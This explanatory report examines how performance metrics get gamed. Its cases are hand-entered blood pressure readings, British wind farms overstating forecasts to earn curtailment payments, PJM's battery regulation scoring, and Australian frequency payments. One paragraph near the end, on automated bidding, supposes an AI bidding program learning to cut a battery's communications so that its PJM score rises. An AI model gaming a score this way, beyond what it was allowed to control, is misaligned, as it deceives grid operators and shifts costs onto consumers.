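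Staff still chose what to record when devices measured blood pressure automatically. At the 11 clinics, readings of 138 remained more common than expected, especially as the last reading for patients with hypertension. The health workers in von Dadelszen and colleagues' trials also used digital devices but typed in the results. Averaging each woman's readings removed most of the excess of readings ending in zero, but the shortage of readings at the referral threshold in Pakistan remained.

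A pilot in Shanghai sent readings directly from the cuff to the patient's record. *Pilot Study of Intelligent Office Blood Pressure Measurement Model in Shanghai, China* (Wu, Yan and colleagues, 2024) compared 2,909 patients measured this way with 5,744 similar patients whose results staff had entered by hand. Blood pressure was below the 140/90 target in 42.0% of patients with directly recorded readings and 90.2% of those with hand-entered ones. The hand-entered values clustered at a few numbers below the target, such as 130 and 132, while no final digit was unusually common among the directly recorded values.

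Payment is a plausible explanation. Wu and colleagues suggest that doctors may have been trying to meet the city's control targets, and *Quality and Performance Measurement in Primary Diabetes Care* reports that family doctors in urban China described altering patients' values to reach targets. But the hand-entered records also included home readings that patients reported by telephone, perhaps often from memory, so the difference of 48 percentage points does not measure how much doctors altered readings.

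The spread of the readings also casts doubt on the hand-entered records. The cuff system averaged two or three measurements per patient, which should have made its results vary less than single readings, but their standard deviation was 15.7 mmHg, compared with 8.7 mmHg for the hand-entered values. A 2018 survey in Shanghai had put the rate of blood pressure control at about 37%, much closer to the result from the connected cuffs than to the hand-entered one.

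Direct recording would not have fixed the error in von Dadelszen and colleagues' study, where the devices displayed a diastolic pressure of 62 too often, apparently because of a software flaw. Staff can still repeat a measurement until it passes, unless the system keeps every reading and averages them by a fixed rule. They can also still exempt patients from the payment figures.

Accurate cuffs can also cost a clinic money. After the health system that ran the 11 clinics began to install the cuffs, its publicly reported control rate fell from over 80% in 2011 to 73.5% in 2013. A clinic that expects such a fall has a reason to keep its old gauges. Kottke and colleagues suggest that payment programs may have to require all participants to use automatic measurement, so that clinics with better equipment no longer compete against clinics whose less accurate readings make their results look better.

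## Wind farm output forecasts used to balance the grid and to set compensation

Britain's grid operator uses wind farms' forecasts of their own output to keep the supply of electricity equal to demand. It sometimes pays a farm to switch off, and the payment depends on the same forecast. The forecast is then hard to check, because nobody can observe what the farm would have produced.

### From forecast to payment

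If supply and demand drift apart, the grid's frequency moves away from its target, and in the worst case the result is a blackout. Keeping them equal is the job of the National Energy System Operator, known as NESO since 2024 and before that as ESO. Intini and Waterson (2023), in *Strategic behaviour by wind generators*, describe how generators and the operator deal with each half-hour:

1. Generators sell their power in advance, under contracts or on short-term markets.
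2. One hour before delivery, each generator submits a *final physical notification*, its best estimate of what it will produce. A wind farm also names the price at which it would accept an order to produce less.
3. If the wind farms in a region would produce more than the power lines can carry away, the control room orders some of them to cut their output. This is called *curtailment*. The operator prefers farms with low prices, but the bottleneck's location limits its choice.
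4. The operator pays each curtailed farm its price for every megawatt-hour between its notified output and the level ordered. The farm also keeps the income from the power it had already sold.

The operator then buys replacement power on the other side of the bottleneck. This happens often in Scotland, which produced 47% of Britain's wind power in 2019 but has limited connections to England, where most customers live.

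Suppose a 100 MW farm expects to produce 60 MW but tells the grid operator it will produce 72 MW, and the control room switches it off for half an hour, with compensation of £70 per megawatt-hour. The grid operator pays for 36 MWh instead of 30, so the farm receives £2,520 instead of £2,100, a gain of £420. The control room has also removed 12 MW less than it believes. If supply matched demand beforehand and a gas plant in England replaces the full 72 MW, the grid has 12 MW too much. If the control room corrects this by turning another plant down by 12 MW, the grid will be 12 MW short when the farm restarts and the gas plant reduces its output by 72 MW.

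Curtailment can be profitable even for a farm that forecasts honestly. In the period Intini and Waterson studied, most Scottish wind power came from farms that earned a subsidy of just under £50 for each megawatt-hour they generated. For each megawatt-hour curtailed, a farm lost that subsidy but received almost £70 on average from the operator. The farm in the example gives up no subsidy on the 6 MWh it could never have produced, so the whole payment for that amount is profit.

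Grid rules require an honest best estimate of output, but for years a wrong estimate cost the farm nothing. The market's rules include a charge on the gap between notified and metered output, but ESO's *PN Inaccuracy* (2024) confirms that the rate was £0 per megawatt-hour.

### Overstatement at 107 Scottish farms

Intini and Waterson compared notified output with actual output at 107 subsidised Scottish wind farms over 509 days in 2018 and 2019. They added curtailed energy back to actual output so that farms that obeyed orders to cut production would not appear to have overstated their output. On average, the farms together notified 7,518 MWh a day more than they produced, which is about 15% of the notified total and equivalent to a constant 313 MW.

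They then asked whether the gap grew when farms could expect to be paid for stopping. They estimated the probability of curtailment on each day from the wind forecast, national demand and the state of the Western Link, none of which the farms controlled. The Western Link, an undersea cable that provided almost a third of the capacity between Scotland and England, repeatedly broke down. The gap grew with the estimated probability, and was 2,100 to 3,400 MWh larger on a day when curtailment was certain than on a day when it was impossible, depending on the statistical method.

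For a given wind forecast, each extra megawatt-hour of output that a farm notified was associated with 0.20 to 0.26 MWh more curtailment. A farm that overstates its expected output may therefore raise both its chance of being paid and the amount it receives.

The study is good evidence that notifications were too high, because random forecasting errors would mostly have cancelled out over 509 days. It is weaker evidence that farms overstated in order to be paid. A farm with a careless forecasting model might overstate by the same percentage every day. Its gap in megawatt-hours would then be largest on windy days, when curtailment is also most likely. The final test did not adjust separately for wind. As a share of notified output, the gap was smaller on days with curtailment (11%) than on days without it (26%).

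The cable failures are a cleaner test because a technical fault changes the chance of curtailment without changing the wind. The average gap was almost identical with the cable out of service (7,476 MWh) and working (7,559 MWh). There happened to be less wind during the outages, so the gap was a somewhat larger share of notified output then (16% against 13%). Intini and Waterson's text reports a much bigger difference (13,937 against 11,220 MWh), but those figures appear to include the curtailed energy itself, which rises when the cable fails.

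The method may also miss some overstatement, because the operator calculates curtailed energy from the notification. Adding that energy back to a farm's output probably includes any exaggeration in the total.

Intini and Waterson used daily totals for all the farms combined, which cannot show whether a few farms overstated their forecasts by a lot or many did so by a little. They did not try to identify particular farms. They describe their results as consistent with farms gaming the system, but comparing forecasts with output cannot show what the forecasters intended.

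### Bloomberg's analysis and the replies

Acting on a tip, Bloomberg journalists analysed 30 million market records from 2018 to June 2023, comparing each wind farm's forecasts with its production when it was not curtailed. Of 121 farms, 40 overstated their output by at least 10% on average, and 27 of those by at least 20%, according to Energy Voice. If the 40 farms overstated at a similar rate when the grid operator was paying them to stop, consumers overpaid by about £51 million. The estimate has to rely on this assumption because nobody can measure what a stopped turbine would have generated.

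The differences between farms are more informative than the total. Bloomberg's *Why Wind Farms Are Getting Paid Millions to Turn Off* (2024) reports that some farms forecast very accurately and others understated their output. Traders at companies with accurate forecasts told its reporter, Gavin Finch, that they could see no reason except money for consistent errors at farms only a few miles from their own. Finch said it was difficult to know the motives.

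The energy companies replied that they tried to forecast as accurately as possible and hired outside contractors to do so. They said that wind is sometimes very hard to predict, and that neither the government nor Ofgem, the energy regulator, had ever contacted them about their forecasts. Unpredictable wind is a better explanation for large errors than for errors that nearly always go in the same direction. A faulty model could also cause errors in one direction, but a company that compared its forecasts with its metered output would soon find the fault.

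In *FPN Good Industry Practice* (2025), the grid operator NESO compares a wind farm with its extension. Both used the same forecasting provider, but NESO curtailed one much more than the other. The heavily curtailed one had only a marginally higher net error, which points away from deliberate exaggeration. However, this is a single pair, and the provider may have used the same method for both, so the comparison is limited evidence of what happened at other wind farms.

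Ofgem opened an investigation the day Bloomberg's report appeared and asked the grid operator to look into the matter. Ofgem promised enforcement if it found "egregious action or market abuse", according to City A.M.'s *Ofgem to investigate claims of wind farms overcharging billpayers millions*. Angus MacNeil, who chaired the House of Commons energy committee, complained that nobody checked the farms' own estimates (quoted in AGCC's *Ofgem opens investigation into windfarm behaviour*).

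### Two settlements about price

In the months after Bloomberg's report, two Scottish wind farms agreed to make payments over excessive prices, not overstated output. Dorenell paid £5.53 million after Ofgem found that it had charged too much to reduce its output. Its prices did not properly reflect the payments it avoided under a government subsidy scheme when it stopped generating. Beatrice, an offshore farm, paid £33.14 million for the same kind of breach, according to Bloomberg's *UK Wind Farm to Pay £33 Million for Breaching Market Rules* (2024). Both companies said the breach was unintentional.

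In the worked example, Ofgem would object to the £70, not the 36 MWh. Bloomberg had separately calculated that Dorenell overstated its forecasts by about 26% and Beatrice by 6% to 10%, but the settlements neither confirm nor refute those figures.

Lowering the price paid for curtailment would still leave wind farms an incentive to overstate their output. Intini and Waterson proposed limiting curtailment payments to slightly more than the lost subsidy, and calculated that a price of £50 would have cut the payments in their sample by 28%. At that price, the farm in the example would still gain £300 by notifying 72 MW instead of 60.

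### Two limits on error

The grid operator chose to set standards of accuracy. Its current rules are in NESO's *Guidance Note* (2026), which defines two monthly scores. Let *N* be a farm's notified output in a half-hour, *M* its metered output and *C* its available capacity. Then

net error = Σ(*N* − *M*) / Σ*C*

absolute error = Σ|*N* − *M*| / Σ*C*

where the sums run over every half-hour in the month except those in which the farm was following an order to change its output. In the net error, notifying too much in one half-hour cancels notifying too little in another. In the absolute error, both count against the farm.

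A wind farm should keep its net error between −3% and 3% and its absolute error below 9.4%. The operator set these limits by taking each wind farm's worst month in 2023 and using the level that the best tenth of onshore farms achieved. The net limit is mainly meant to make payments fair, and the absolute limit to reduce the control room's uncertainty.

The table shows why one score is not enough, using a 100 MW farm with all its turbines available.

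| Notified output compared with metered output | Net error | Absolute error | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 MW too high half the time, 12 MW too low otherwise | 0% | 12% | Fails the absolute limit |
| Always 4 MW too high | 4% | 4% | Fails the net limit |
| 12 MW too high a quarter of the time, 4 MW too low otherwise | 0% | 6% | Passes both |

If there were only a net limit, the first farm would pass even though the control room could never rely on its forecasts. The second farm could overstate its output all year if there were only an absolute limit.

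The absolute score can even reward bias. Suppose a farm has a 60% chance of producing 60 MW and a 40% chance of producing 40 MW, for an average of 52 MW. If it always notifies 52 MW, its net error is zero but its absolute error is 9.6%, just over the limit. If it always notifies 60 MW, its absolute error falls to 8%, but it overstates its output by 8 MW on average, which only the net limit can detect.

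### Passing both tests while overstating

The third farm in the table games both limits by overstating its forecast output when it expects curtailment and slightly understating it the rest of the time. Both scores look good, yet every payment for stopping includes 12 MW that the farm could not have produced. Ordinary forecasting errors leave little room for this, because the median absolute error for wind and solar farms in 2025 was already about 9%, so a farm with an unusually good forecast would have the most room to exaggerate.

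A farm that can predict curtailment may not need to understate its output at all. Suppose a 100 MW farm overstates its forecast output by 12 MW in 25 of every 100 half-hours, and the operator curtails it in 20 of those 25. The calculation excludes the 20 curtailed half-hours, which leaves five overstated ones among the 80 that count. The net error is then 5 × 12 / 80 = 0.75 MW, or 0.75% of capacity.

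NESO began leaving curtailed half-hours out of the accuracy calculation in its September 2026 rules, because farms had objected that frequent curtailment hid some of their competitors' inaccuracy. A farm that stops on command matches its order perfectly, and the old method counted this as an accurate half-hour. The new method is therefore slightly stricter. NESO calculated that applying it to the 2023 data would have produced looser limits of 3.7% and 10.5%, but kept the old ones. Neither method measures overstatement in the half-hours for which a farm receives curtailment payments.

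Dividing by capacity also makes some biases look small. If a 100 MW farm produces 30 MW on average and its notifications are 10% too high, the error is 3 MW, or 3% of its capacity. The farm would be on Bloomberg's list of 40 farms and exactly at the operator's limit.

An independent reading would have to estimate what a stopped farm could have produced, perhaps from local wind measurements or from a similar farm nearby that was still running. During the 2024–25 consultation, one respondent suggested monitoring Power Available, a signal farms send to report how much they could generate. NESO kept its focus on notifications. The signal might help estimate potential output in curtailed half-hours, but it comes from the farm itself, so a farm that misstates its notifications could also misstate this signal.

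### Should errors cost money?

If a company misses the limits, the operator warns it after three months of poor results. After six, the operator may issue a formal notice to the company and to Ofgem, which decides on any enforcement. There is no automatic fine, and the operator does not intend to pursue a single bad month. It also makes allowances for exceptional circumstances.

Some companies have asked why the charge for wrong notifications is still set at zero. ESO replied in 2024 that accuracy is a duty, not something to trade against money. But in February 2026 its successor, NESO, acknowledged in *Data Inaccuracies in the BM* that the commercial incentives for accuracy were probably too weak. That June, it asked the industry whether a charge would work better than guidance.

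A fixed charge for overstating output does not deter a wind farm that is sufficiently likely to be curtailed. Suppose a farm expects the operator to curtail it completely with probability *p* and pay it £70 per megawatt-hour. Each megawatt-hour it overstates earns £70 if it is curtailed and incurs the charge *c* if it is not, so overstating is profitable on average whenever 70*p* is greater than *c*(1 − *p*).

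| Chance of curtailment | Charge needed to remove the gain |
|---|---|
| 20% | £17.50 per MWh |
| 50% | £70 per MWh |
| 80% | £280 per MWh |

A charge high enough to deter overstatement on days when curtailment is likely would also punish honest mistakes heavily on every other day.

Mondaq's *REMA update* describes another proposal with a similar weakness. The proposal would require companies' final notifications to match the power they have sold. A farm that overstated its output would then have to sell power it did not expect to produce, but it would pay for the shortfall only if it was not curtailed. The plan's main purpose is to stop companies from profiting by leaving their sales and production out of balance. Industry responses to NESO were sceptical, mostly because companies feared that the plan would make trading less flexible.

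### Has accuracy improved?

The operator started monitoring wind farms against the limits in March 2025. NESO gives these averages for wind farms:

| Year | Mean net error | Mean absolute error | Units within the net limit in their median month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 6.95% | 14.03% | 107 |
| 2024 | 5.03% | 11.28% | 128 |
| 2025 | 3.36% | 9.10% | 162 |

NESO attributes the improvement in forecasts to better forecasting models, more frequent updates and its own discussions with companies. The improvement is large, and many of the farms with the worst forecasts in 2023 improved the most. But more than half of the improvement came before monitoring began. Bloomberg's report, Ofgem's investigation and the operator's first draft of the limits all date from the first half of 2024, and any of them could have made companies more careful. Without a comparison group, it is impossible to tell from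 the figures how much each of these causes contributed.

The scores are also now a target, but they are based on electricity meter readings and are hard to fake in an ordinary half-hour. Forecasts have therefore very probably become more accurate during normal running. The figures give no direct evidence about curtailed half-hours. One participant worried that a fixed limit would encourage accurate farms to become sloppier. The operator has since warned that it may treat a persistent decline in accuracy as a failure even if the farm stays within the limits.

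In June 2026 the operator proposed applying the wind limits to solar farms, and limits of 1.0% net and 2.4% absolute to plants that can control their output, such as gas plants and batteries (NESO, 2026). The final rules, issued on 18 September, raised the 2.4% limit to 2.6% and delayed the start from October to 1 January 2027. Accurate notifications already matter to some of these plants because, since July 2026, a unit without a valid one has counted as unavailable for frequency support, according to ESS News' *Ofgem approves rule changes for UK frequency response markets*.

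Half of the controllable plants had an absolute error of 2.56% or less in 2025, but for the worst tenth it was above 40%. NESO found batteries whose meters recorded power flowing in the wrong direction, and small units that used or produced power without submitting any notification. Many of these look like mistakes from which nobody profits, so a large error at a wind farm does not prove a motive either.

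### Higher bills and a less reliable forecast

The cost to consumers is the better documented harm. Bloomberg estimated it at £51 million over five and a half years, or about £9 million a year. The estimate depends on an assumption about curtailed periods, but it starts from metered output at individual farms. For comparison, grid bottlenecks cost about £800 million in total in 2022, including payments to gas plants.

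The operational risk is plausible but much less well measured. NESO's *Types of Information Inaccuracies* explains that the control room does not trust the notifications, so it uses its own forecasts to judge whether Britain will have enough spare generation. This protects it from exaggerated notifications. However, an honest notification would include a company's decision to stop its turbines because the market price has fallen below zero, which a weather forecast cannot predict.

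The same document describes a risk to the grid's frequency when curtailed farms return to normal output, as in the worked example. To manage the uncertainty, the control room brings wind farms back in stages and sometimes schedules conventional power stations in their place. These precautions make the grid safer but cost money and waste wind.

An error of 12 MW at one farm matters little on a national grid. If 100 farms each had an independent error of about 12 MW in either direction, most of the errors would cancel, and the total error would typically be about 120 MW. If all 100 overstated by 12 MW, it would be 1,200 MW. Payment for curtailment gives farms behind the same bottleneck a reason to overstate at the same time, when the control room most needs their errors to cancel.

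The operator's documents describe these dangers but do not count how often they have occurred, or identify any power cut, overloaded line or frequency deviation caused by an overstated notification. Watt-Logic's *Is Ofgem failing in its statutory duties* (2026), a strongly critical blog post, describes a period of low frequency on 23 June 2026 and control-room engineers' complaints about poor forecasting. The operator's chief executive called the engineers' allegations false. The post does not connect the event with wind farms exaggerating their output.

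## Grid frequency telemetry used to pay batteries and power plants

Grid frequency is one of the hardest safety readings to falsify because anyone with a meter and a wall socket can measure it. Grid operators also pay batteries and power plants to help keep it steady. On the largest US grid, batteries earned good scores while sometimes widening the gap between supply and demand, even though every reading was correct.

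### Why frequency matters

The generators on a grid spin in step, and their speed sets the frequency of the current, which is 50 cycles a second (50 hertz) in Europe and Australia and 60 in North America. When customers use more power than the plants produce, the extra energy comes from the spinning generators, which slow down. A surplus speeds them up. If the frequency moves too far from its normal level, generators disconnect to avoid damage, which makes a shortage worse. Automatic switches then cut off some customers to prevent a general blackout.

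Operators correct most imbalances long before that, through a service called *frequency regulation*. Every few seconds, a computer instructs batteries and power plants to raise or lower their output. They send back *telemetry*, automatic readings of what they are producing. The control room uses these readings to check whether the batteries and plants are responding, and the operator uses them to calculate what each one has earned.

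PJM, the largest US grid operator, runs one part of a bigger interconnected system, so frequency alone does not show whether its own area is in balance. It uses a number called *area control error* (ACE). Bhattacharjee, Benner and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability Assessment of Regulating Reserve Product Bifurcation in PJM*, give the formula, which without a correction for meter error is

ACE = (*NI*ₐ − *NI*ₛ) − 10*B*(*F*ₐ − *F*ₛ)

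Here *NI*ₐ and *NI*ₛ are the actual and scheduled flows of power to neighbouring areas, and *F*ₐ and *F*ₛ are the actual and scheduled frequency. *B* is a negative number that sets PJM's share of the frequency correction. Suppose PJM exports 100 MW less than scheduled, the frequency is 0.01 hertz too low, and *B* is −1,000 MW per tenth of a hertz. The ACE is then −100 − 100 = −200 MW, so PJM needs 200 MW more.

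### Paying plants to follow a signal

In 2011 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates US wholesale power markets, ordered grid operators to pay for this service by performance. Its order, *Frequency Regulation Compensation in the Organized Wholesale Power Markets*, found existing payments unfair because plants differ in how quickly and accurately they can follow the operator's signal.

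PJM sent out two signals. Steam plants and gas turbines mostly followed a slow one, and batteries followed a fast one. Because a battery soon runs empty or full, PJM designed the fast signal to be *energy neutral*, meaning that charging and discharging would balance within 15 minutes.

PJM then gave each plant a *performance score*. Until October 2025 the score was the average of three parts, which Croop (2016), in *Performance Scoring*, describes:

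- *Accuracy* was the correlation between the signal and the plant's response over five minutes.
- *Delay* measured how late the response was at the point of best correlation.
- *Precision* measured the size of the gap between the signal and the response.

PJM allowed 10 seconds for communication. In Croop's examples, a response that exactly matched the signal after a 10-second delay scored 100%, and one delayed by 30 seconds scored 91.2%. An instantaneous response, which no real plant could manage, would have scored 96.2%. The score measured agreement with the signal, and PJM assumed that the signal was what the grid needed.

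Plants earned money for the capacity they held ready and for *mileage*, the total up-and-down movement that the signal asked for. PJM multiplied both payments by the score, and still does. PJM's *Regulation Redesign Phase 2* (2026) gives the current formulas for each five minutes:

capacity payment = MW × score × capacity price / 12

mileage payment = MW × score × (actual mileage / historic mileage) × mileage price / 12

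The fast signal moved much more than the slow one, so paying for movement favoured batteries under the earlier rules. PJM estimated how much a fast megawatt was worth to the grid compared with a slow one, a figure known as the *benefits factor*. FERC insisted that payments reflect actual movement. PJM removed the benefits factor from its payments in January 2013 but warned that this could cause operational problems, according to Mondaq.

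### A battery that obeys and makes things worse

Suppose the grid needs 100 MW more, and the slower plants supply all of it. A battery with 30 MW assigned to regulation has been discharging for several minutes, so the energy-neutral signal now switches it to recharging at 30 MW. The battery follows the signal perfectly, but the grid gains only a net 70 MW.

PJM's current score, set out in the operating manual of PJM (2026), keeps only the precision part, which makes the cost of disobedience easy to calculate:

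score = 1 − average of |*R* − *S*| / (0.5*S̄* + 0.5*A*)

*R* is the plant's response, *S* the signal, *S̄* the signal's average size and *A* the assigned capacity. In this example *S̄* and *A* are both 30 MW. The table assumes a capacity price of $40 per MW for an hour and leaves out mileage.

| What the battery does | Extra power reaching the grid | Score | Pay for five minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
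| Recharges at 30 MW, as instructed | 70 MW | 100% | $100 |
| Recharges at 15 MW | 85 MW | 50% | $50 |
| Stays idle | 100 MW | 0% | $0 |

The more the battery helps, the less it earns.

PJM (2013) called the first year of the new payments a success, with control of the system as good as before or better. But the payments attracted more batteries, and in May 2015 PJM reported that hundreds of megawatts of fast resources were at times following their energy-neutral signal in a way that hindered PJM's control of the ACE, according to its account in FERC's *Order on Contested Settlement* (2020). This resembles the extremal failure that Manheim and Garrabrant describe, because following the signal was a good guide to helping the grid only while batteries were a small part of the fleet.

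PJM first limited its use of batteries. In December 2015, it lowered the cap on fast resources' share of regulation from 62% to 40%, and in effect to 26.2% during certain morning and evening hours.

### What PJM changed in 2017

The caps limited the damage but did not change the instruction. PJM's *Conditional Neutrality* (2016) explains that the old controller brought the fast signal back to zero regardless of what the grid needed. The slow signal did not adjust for the fast one. In January 2017 PJM linked the two signals. The new controller estimated how much charge a typical battery had left and signaled the slower plants to adjust their output so that the battery could recover.

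In the example, the controller would ask the slower plants for 130 MW, so the battery could recharge at 30 MW while the grid received its full 100 MW. If the slower plants could supply only 100 MW, the battery would have to wait to recharge, and if they could supply only 80 MW, it would have to discharge at 20 MW. PJM called this *conditional neutrality* because batteries returned to a neutral charge only when conditions allowed. It set the period at 30 minutes instead of 15.

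Battery owners filed complaints with FERC in April 2017. Two developers, RES and Invenergy, said the longer periods of charging and discharging would shorten their batteries' lives and reduce their pay, according to the Troutman Energy Report (2017). The Energy Storage Association, a trade group, complained that the signal now stayed at its limit almost daily to remove surplus power (quoted in Utility Dive).

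The arithmetic supports the objection about pay. A 30 MW battery that stores 7.5 MWh can discharge at full power for 15 minutes. If the signal stays at full discharge for half an hour, the battery can follow it for only the first 15 minutes, even if it starts fully charged. It would score 50% under the current formula, although its owner built it to follow the signal PJM used at the time.

The owners' case against the new signal itself was weaker. Two months before its complaint, the Energy Storage Association (2017) had called conditional neutrality "well designed and appropriate", provided that PJM valued fast resources properly. It also wrote that the signal would control the ACE well if every resource were a fast one. The association's agreement on the technical point is useful because it opposed PJM in the dispute, and most of what is known about the harm comes from PJM, which was defending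 its own decisions. The harm PJM described was poorer control of the imbalance, which is much less serious than a blackout.

In March 2018 FERC partly upheld the association's complaint, finding that PJM's official tariff left out the settings of the fast signal and the method for calculating the benefits factor. It rejected PJM's plan to change the market further. PJM and the battery owners then negotiated a settlement, which FERC approved in 2020.

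Under the settlement, PJM paid the affected batteries for 42 months based on their current score or their average score just before the 2017 change, whichever was higher. A battery whose score had dropped from 95% to 80% was still paid as if it scored 95%, so its owner gained nothing by raising the score to 90%. However, PJM could suspend the arrangement if the battery's average fell 7% or more below its October 2018 level. The independent market monitor objected that the owners had not proved any damage and would earn more than they had before 2017. FERC replied that the monitor had given no evidence for the claim about earnings, and accepted the deal as a reasonable compromise without deciding who was right about the signal. Invenergy cited a PJM estimate that the deal would cost about $8 million.

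The settlement also made a better signal possible, since the owners promised not to oppose a redesign merely because it used a single signal or dropped energy neutrality.

### One signal for everyone

That redesign began on 1 October 2025, ten years after PJM reported the problem. Every plant now follows the same signal, whatever its technology. PJM also dropped accuracy and delay from the score, leaving only precision. This makes the score stricter on slow plants. In Croop's example, the plant that was 30 seconds late had a precision score of 79.0%.

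*Regulation Redesign Phase 1 Production Update* (Olaleye, 2025) reports that storage still did well, with an average score of 93% on the old fast signal in September 2025 and 94% on the common signal in October. Steam plants averaged 79% in October. These scores show that batteries can follow the new signal, but not whether the signal is right, since batteries also scored well when it was wrong.

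How often the signal is stuck at its upper or lower limit is a better measure of control, because PJM then has no regulation left to call on in that direction. *Regulation Redesign Phase 1 Clearing & Pricing Update* (Olaleye, 2026) reports that this happened less often after the change, but attributes the improvement to the amount of regulation PJM buys, which PJM changed at the same time. PJM also stopped using the benefits factor, which had let one megawatt from a battery count as up to 2.9 megawatts. It therefore has more real megawatts available for the same requirement, which would improve control whichever signal the batteries and power plants followed.

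In the second phase, which began on 1 December 2026, PJM buys upward and downward regulation separately, so a plant can now offer one without the other (PJM Inside Lines' *Regulation Redesign Enters Final Phase* (2026)). In a simulation of four weeks from 2024, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, who work for PJM, found that the split reduced the average size of the ACE by about 20% in spring, autumn and winter, and 9% in summer. They assumed perfect forecasts and did not study how well the controller that produces the signal performs.

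PJM still pays batteries more for following its signal closely, but that signal no longer returns to neutral regardless of the grid's needs. If a future controller has another flaw, the batteries that follow its signal most closely will again earn the most.

### Australia pays for the effect on frequency

In the market covering eastern and southern Australia, the operator, AEMO, recovered the cost of frequency regulation until June 2025 by charging the plants that made it necessary. WattClarity, a website that covers the market, describes that method as one-sided. Since 8 June 2025, *frequency performance payments* have also rewarded plants that improve frequency. Plants that make it worse fund those rewards, so charges and rewards add up to zero.

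AEMO's *Rule change requests* (2026) describes how this works:

1. AEMO gives each large plant a target for its output in each five-minute interval. The path from one target to the next is the plant's *reference trajectory*, normally a straight line.
2. Telemetry records the plant's actual output every four seconds.
3. AEMO compares the output with the path, and checks whether the difference helped or harmed frequency.
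4. It combines the results for the five minutes into a *contribution factor*, which can be positive or negative and determines whether the plant receives money or pays. AEMO publishes the exact method in its *Frequency Contribution Factors Procedure*.

A simplified version of the calculation subtracts the reference trajectory from the plant's output at each reading. It keeps the difference unchanged if the grid needs more power, reverses its sign if the grid has too much, and averages the results. Suppose a battery's reference trajectory is flat at zero. It discharges at 30 MW for five minutes, but the grid is short of power only for the first four and has too much in the last. The average is (4 × 30 − 1 × 30)/5 = 18 MW, so the battery earns money, but less than if it had stopped after four minutes.

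If PJM's battery were on this grid and recharged at 30 MW without having planned to, while the grid was short of power, its result would be −30 MW and its owner would pay. If AEMO had scheduled the recharging, the path would be at −30 MW and the result would be zero. That is fair, because AEMO would already have arranged for other plants to cover those 30 MW. The battery earns nothing for making the shortage worse in either case, so this design removes the conflict that PJM had.

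WattClarity's review of the first 44 days covers payments and costs, including the share of energy revenue each type of plant lost to regulation. These figures show who gained and who paid, but not whether the payments steadied the grid. To test that, an analyst would have to compare frequency before and after June 2025, allowing for new batteries and changes in the weather and other rules.

### When the reference is wrong

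The Australian method depends on the reference trajectory being a good estimate of what the plant should have produced. AEMO has found a group of resources for which it would be a poor estimate. Under rules made in 2024, companies can combine home batteries, small generators and flexible customers into one unit that takes part in the market. An *inactive* unit need not follow its targets, and AEMO sets each target equal to the unit's output at the end of the previous interval, while a *hibernated* unit always has a target of zero.

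Suppose a hibernated group of home batteries charges at a steady 6 MW. Measured against a path of zero, it would appear to take 6 MW too much whenever the grid was short of power and to help by 6 MW whenever there was a surplus, even though its behaviour never changed. The company would pay or earn money for reasons unrelated to frequency.

In August 2026 AEMO therefore asked for a rule change that would stop it scoring these units individually. The units would join the *residual*, a group that includes small customers and other equipment without four-second telemetry. AEMO calculates this group's deviation as whatever amount makes the region's total balance, rather than measuring it directly.

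This would protect companies from unfair charges, but a unit that disturbed frequency would share the cost with everyone else in the residual and have little reason to improve. AEMO thinks little would be lost, because communication delays and customers who override the controls make it hard for scattered home batteries to follow a path closely, whatever they are paid. It also says that scoring them only while they are active would require expensive changes to its systems.

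Plants might also influence the reference they are measured against. Large wind and solar farms in Australia can supply forecasts that help set their targets. WattClarity reports that the regulator has significant concerns about farms biasing these forecasts for commercial gain, much as British wind farms may have overstated theirs. A farm that forecasts 50 MW and produces 60 MW looks helpful when the grid is short of power and harmful when there is a surplus. If shortages and surpluses are equally frequent and equally large, the farm gains nothing on average, so to profit it would have to predict which was coming.

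If many farms understated their output at once, their extra power would tend to raise the frequency, and each farm's surplus would then count against that farm. A payment based on the physical state of the grid partly corrects this kind of manipulation, which a payment for matching an instruction cannot do.

### When the telemetry is wrong

A plant cannot fake the frequency of a whole grid, but it could misreport its own output. Suppose an Australian battery delivers 20 MW above its path but reports 30 MW. AEMO calculates the residual from the measured plants' reports, so the missing 10 MW would appear as a shortfall among small customers and others without fast telemetry. That would raise both their charges and the battery's earnings.

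An electricity meter that records total energy would provide an independent reading. If a plant overstated its output by 10 MW for five minutes, it would report about 0.8 MWh more than the meter recorded. The meter would not detect a plant that reported the right total but shifted its reported output by a few seconds to match the grid's needs.

PJM's rules leave room for plants to withhold telemetry. If telemetry fails during a half-hour, PJM scores the plant on the data it received, if that includes at least 15 unbroken minutes. Otherwise, it uses the plant's average score over up to 200 past half-hours. But a plant that chooses to withdraw from regulation scores zero for the rest of its commitment.

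Take the battery that runs empty after 15 minutes of a half-hour at full power:

| What happens in the second 15 minutes | Score for the half-hour |
|---|---|
| The battery stays connected but cannot respond | 50% |
| The owner withdraws it | 100% for the first half, zero afterwards |
| Its telemetry fails | 100% |

An owner who loses the data does better than one who tells PJM that the battery is empty. PJM expects data failures to be rare, and it needs a rule for genuine ones. The loophole's existence doesn't show that anyone has used it. To find out, PJM could test whether telemetry fails more often when batteries are nearly empty or full.

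### Automated bidding

Software is useful in these markets because prices and scores change every few minutes, and a battery owner has to decide when to charge, when to sell and how much regulation to offer. Traders can already buy AI forecasts. In December 2026, Amperon launched a platform that forecasts electricity prices in PJM, according to *Amperon Launches Forecast Platform for PJM Electricity Prices* (2026), an outside contribution to POWER Magazine. Forecasting prices is a much more limited task than choosing bids to raise a performance score, so the launch does not show that software has learned to exploit either payment system.

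A bidding program would learn different strategies depending on what it controls. If it could only choose bids and output, it would have learned under PJM's old rules to recharge on command during a shortage, as human operators did. Under the Australian rules, it would learn to predict the grid's needs and respond to them, which is what AEMO wants. A program that could also restart the battery's communications equipment might discover by trial and error that interrupting communications at the right moment raises its PJM score, even if nobody meant it to cheat.

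## Medical records written by AI and used for billing

In many US clinics, AI tools now draft the patient's record, which other clinicians rely on for care and insurers use to set payment. These tools can influence more of the data than a bidding program, which can influence only a few numbers about a battery.

### From conversation to bill

An *ambient AI scribe* records the conversation between a doctor and a patient and drafts a note for the doctor to check. *AI for Medical Notes and Coding* (2026), a briefing from GAO, the US Congress's audit office, explains that staff known as medical coders, often helped by other software, then turn the note into standard codes for the insurance claim, and that newer tools may assign the codes without them. Some scribes both draft the note and assign the codes, and ASPE, a policy office in the US health department, says scribes can also suggest diagnosis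 codes. According to *Beyond human ears*, one large health system reported that over 7,000 physicians had used scribes in more than 2.5 million visits in 14 months.

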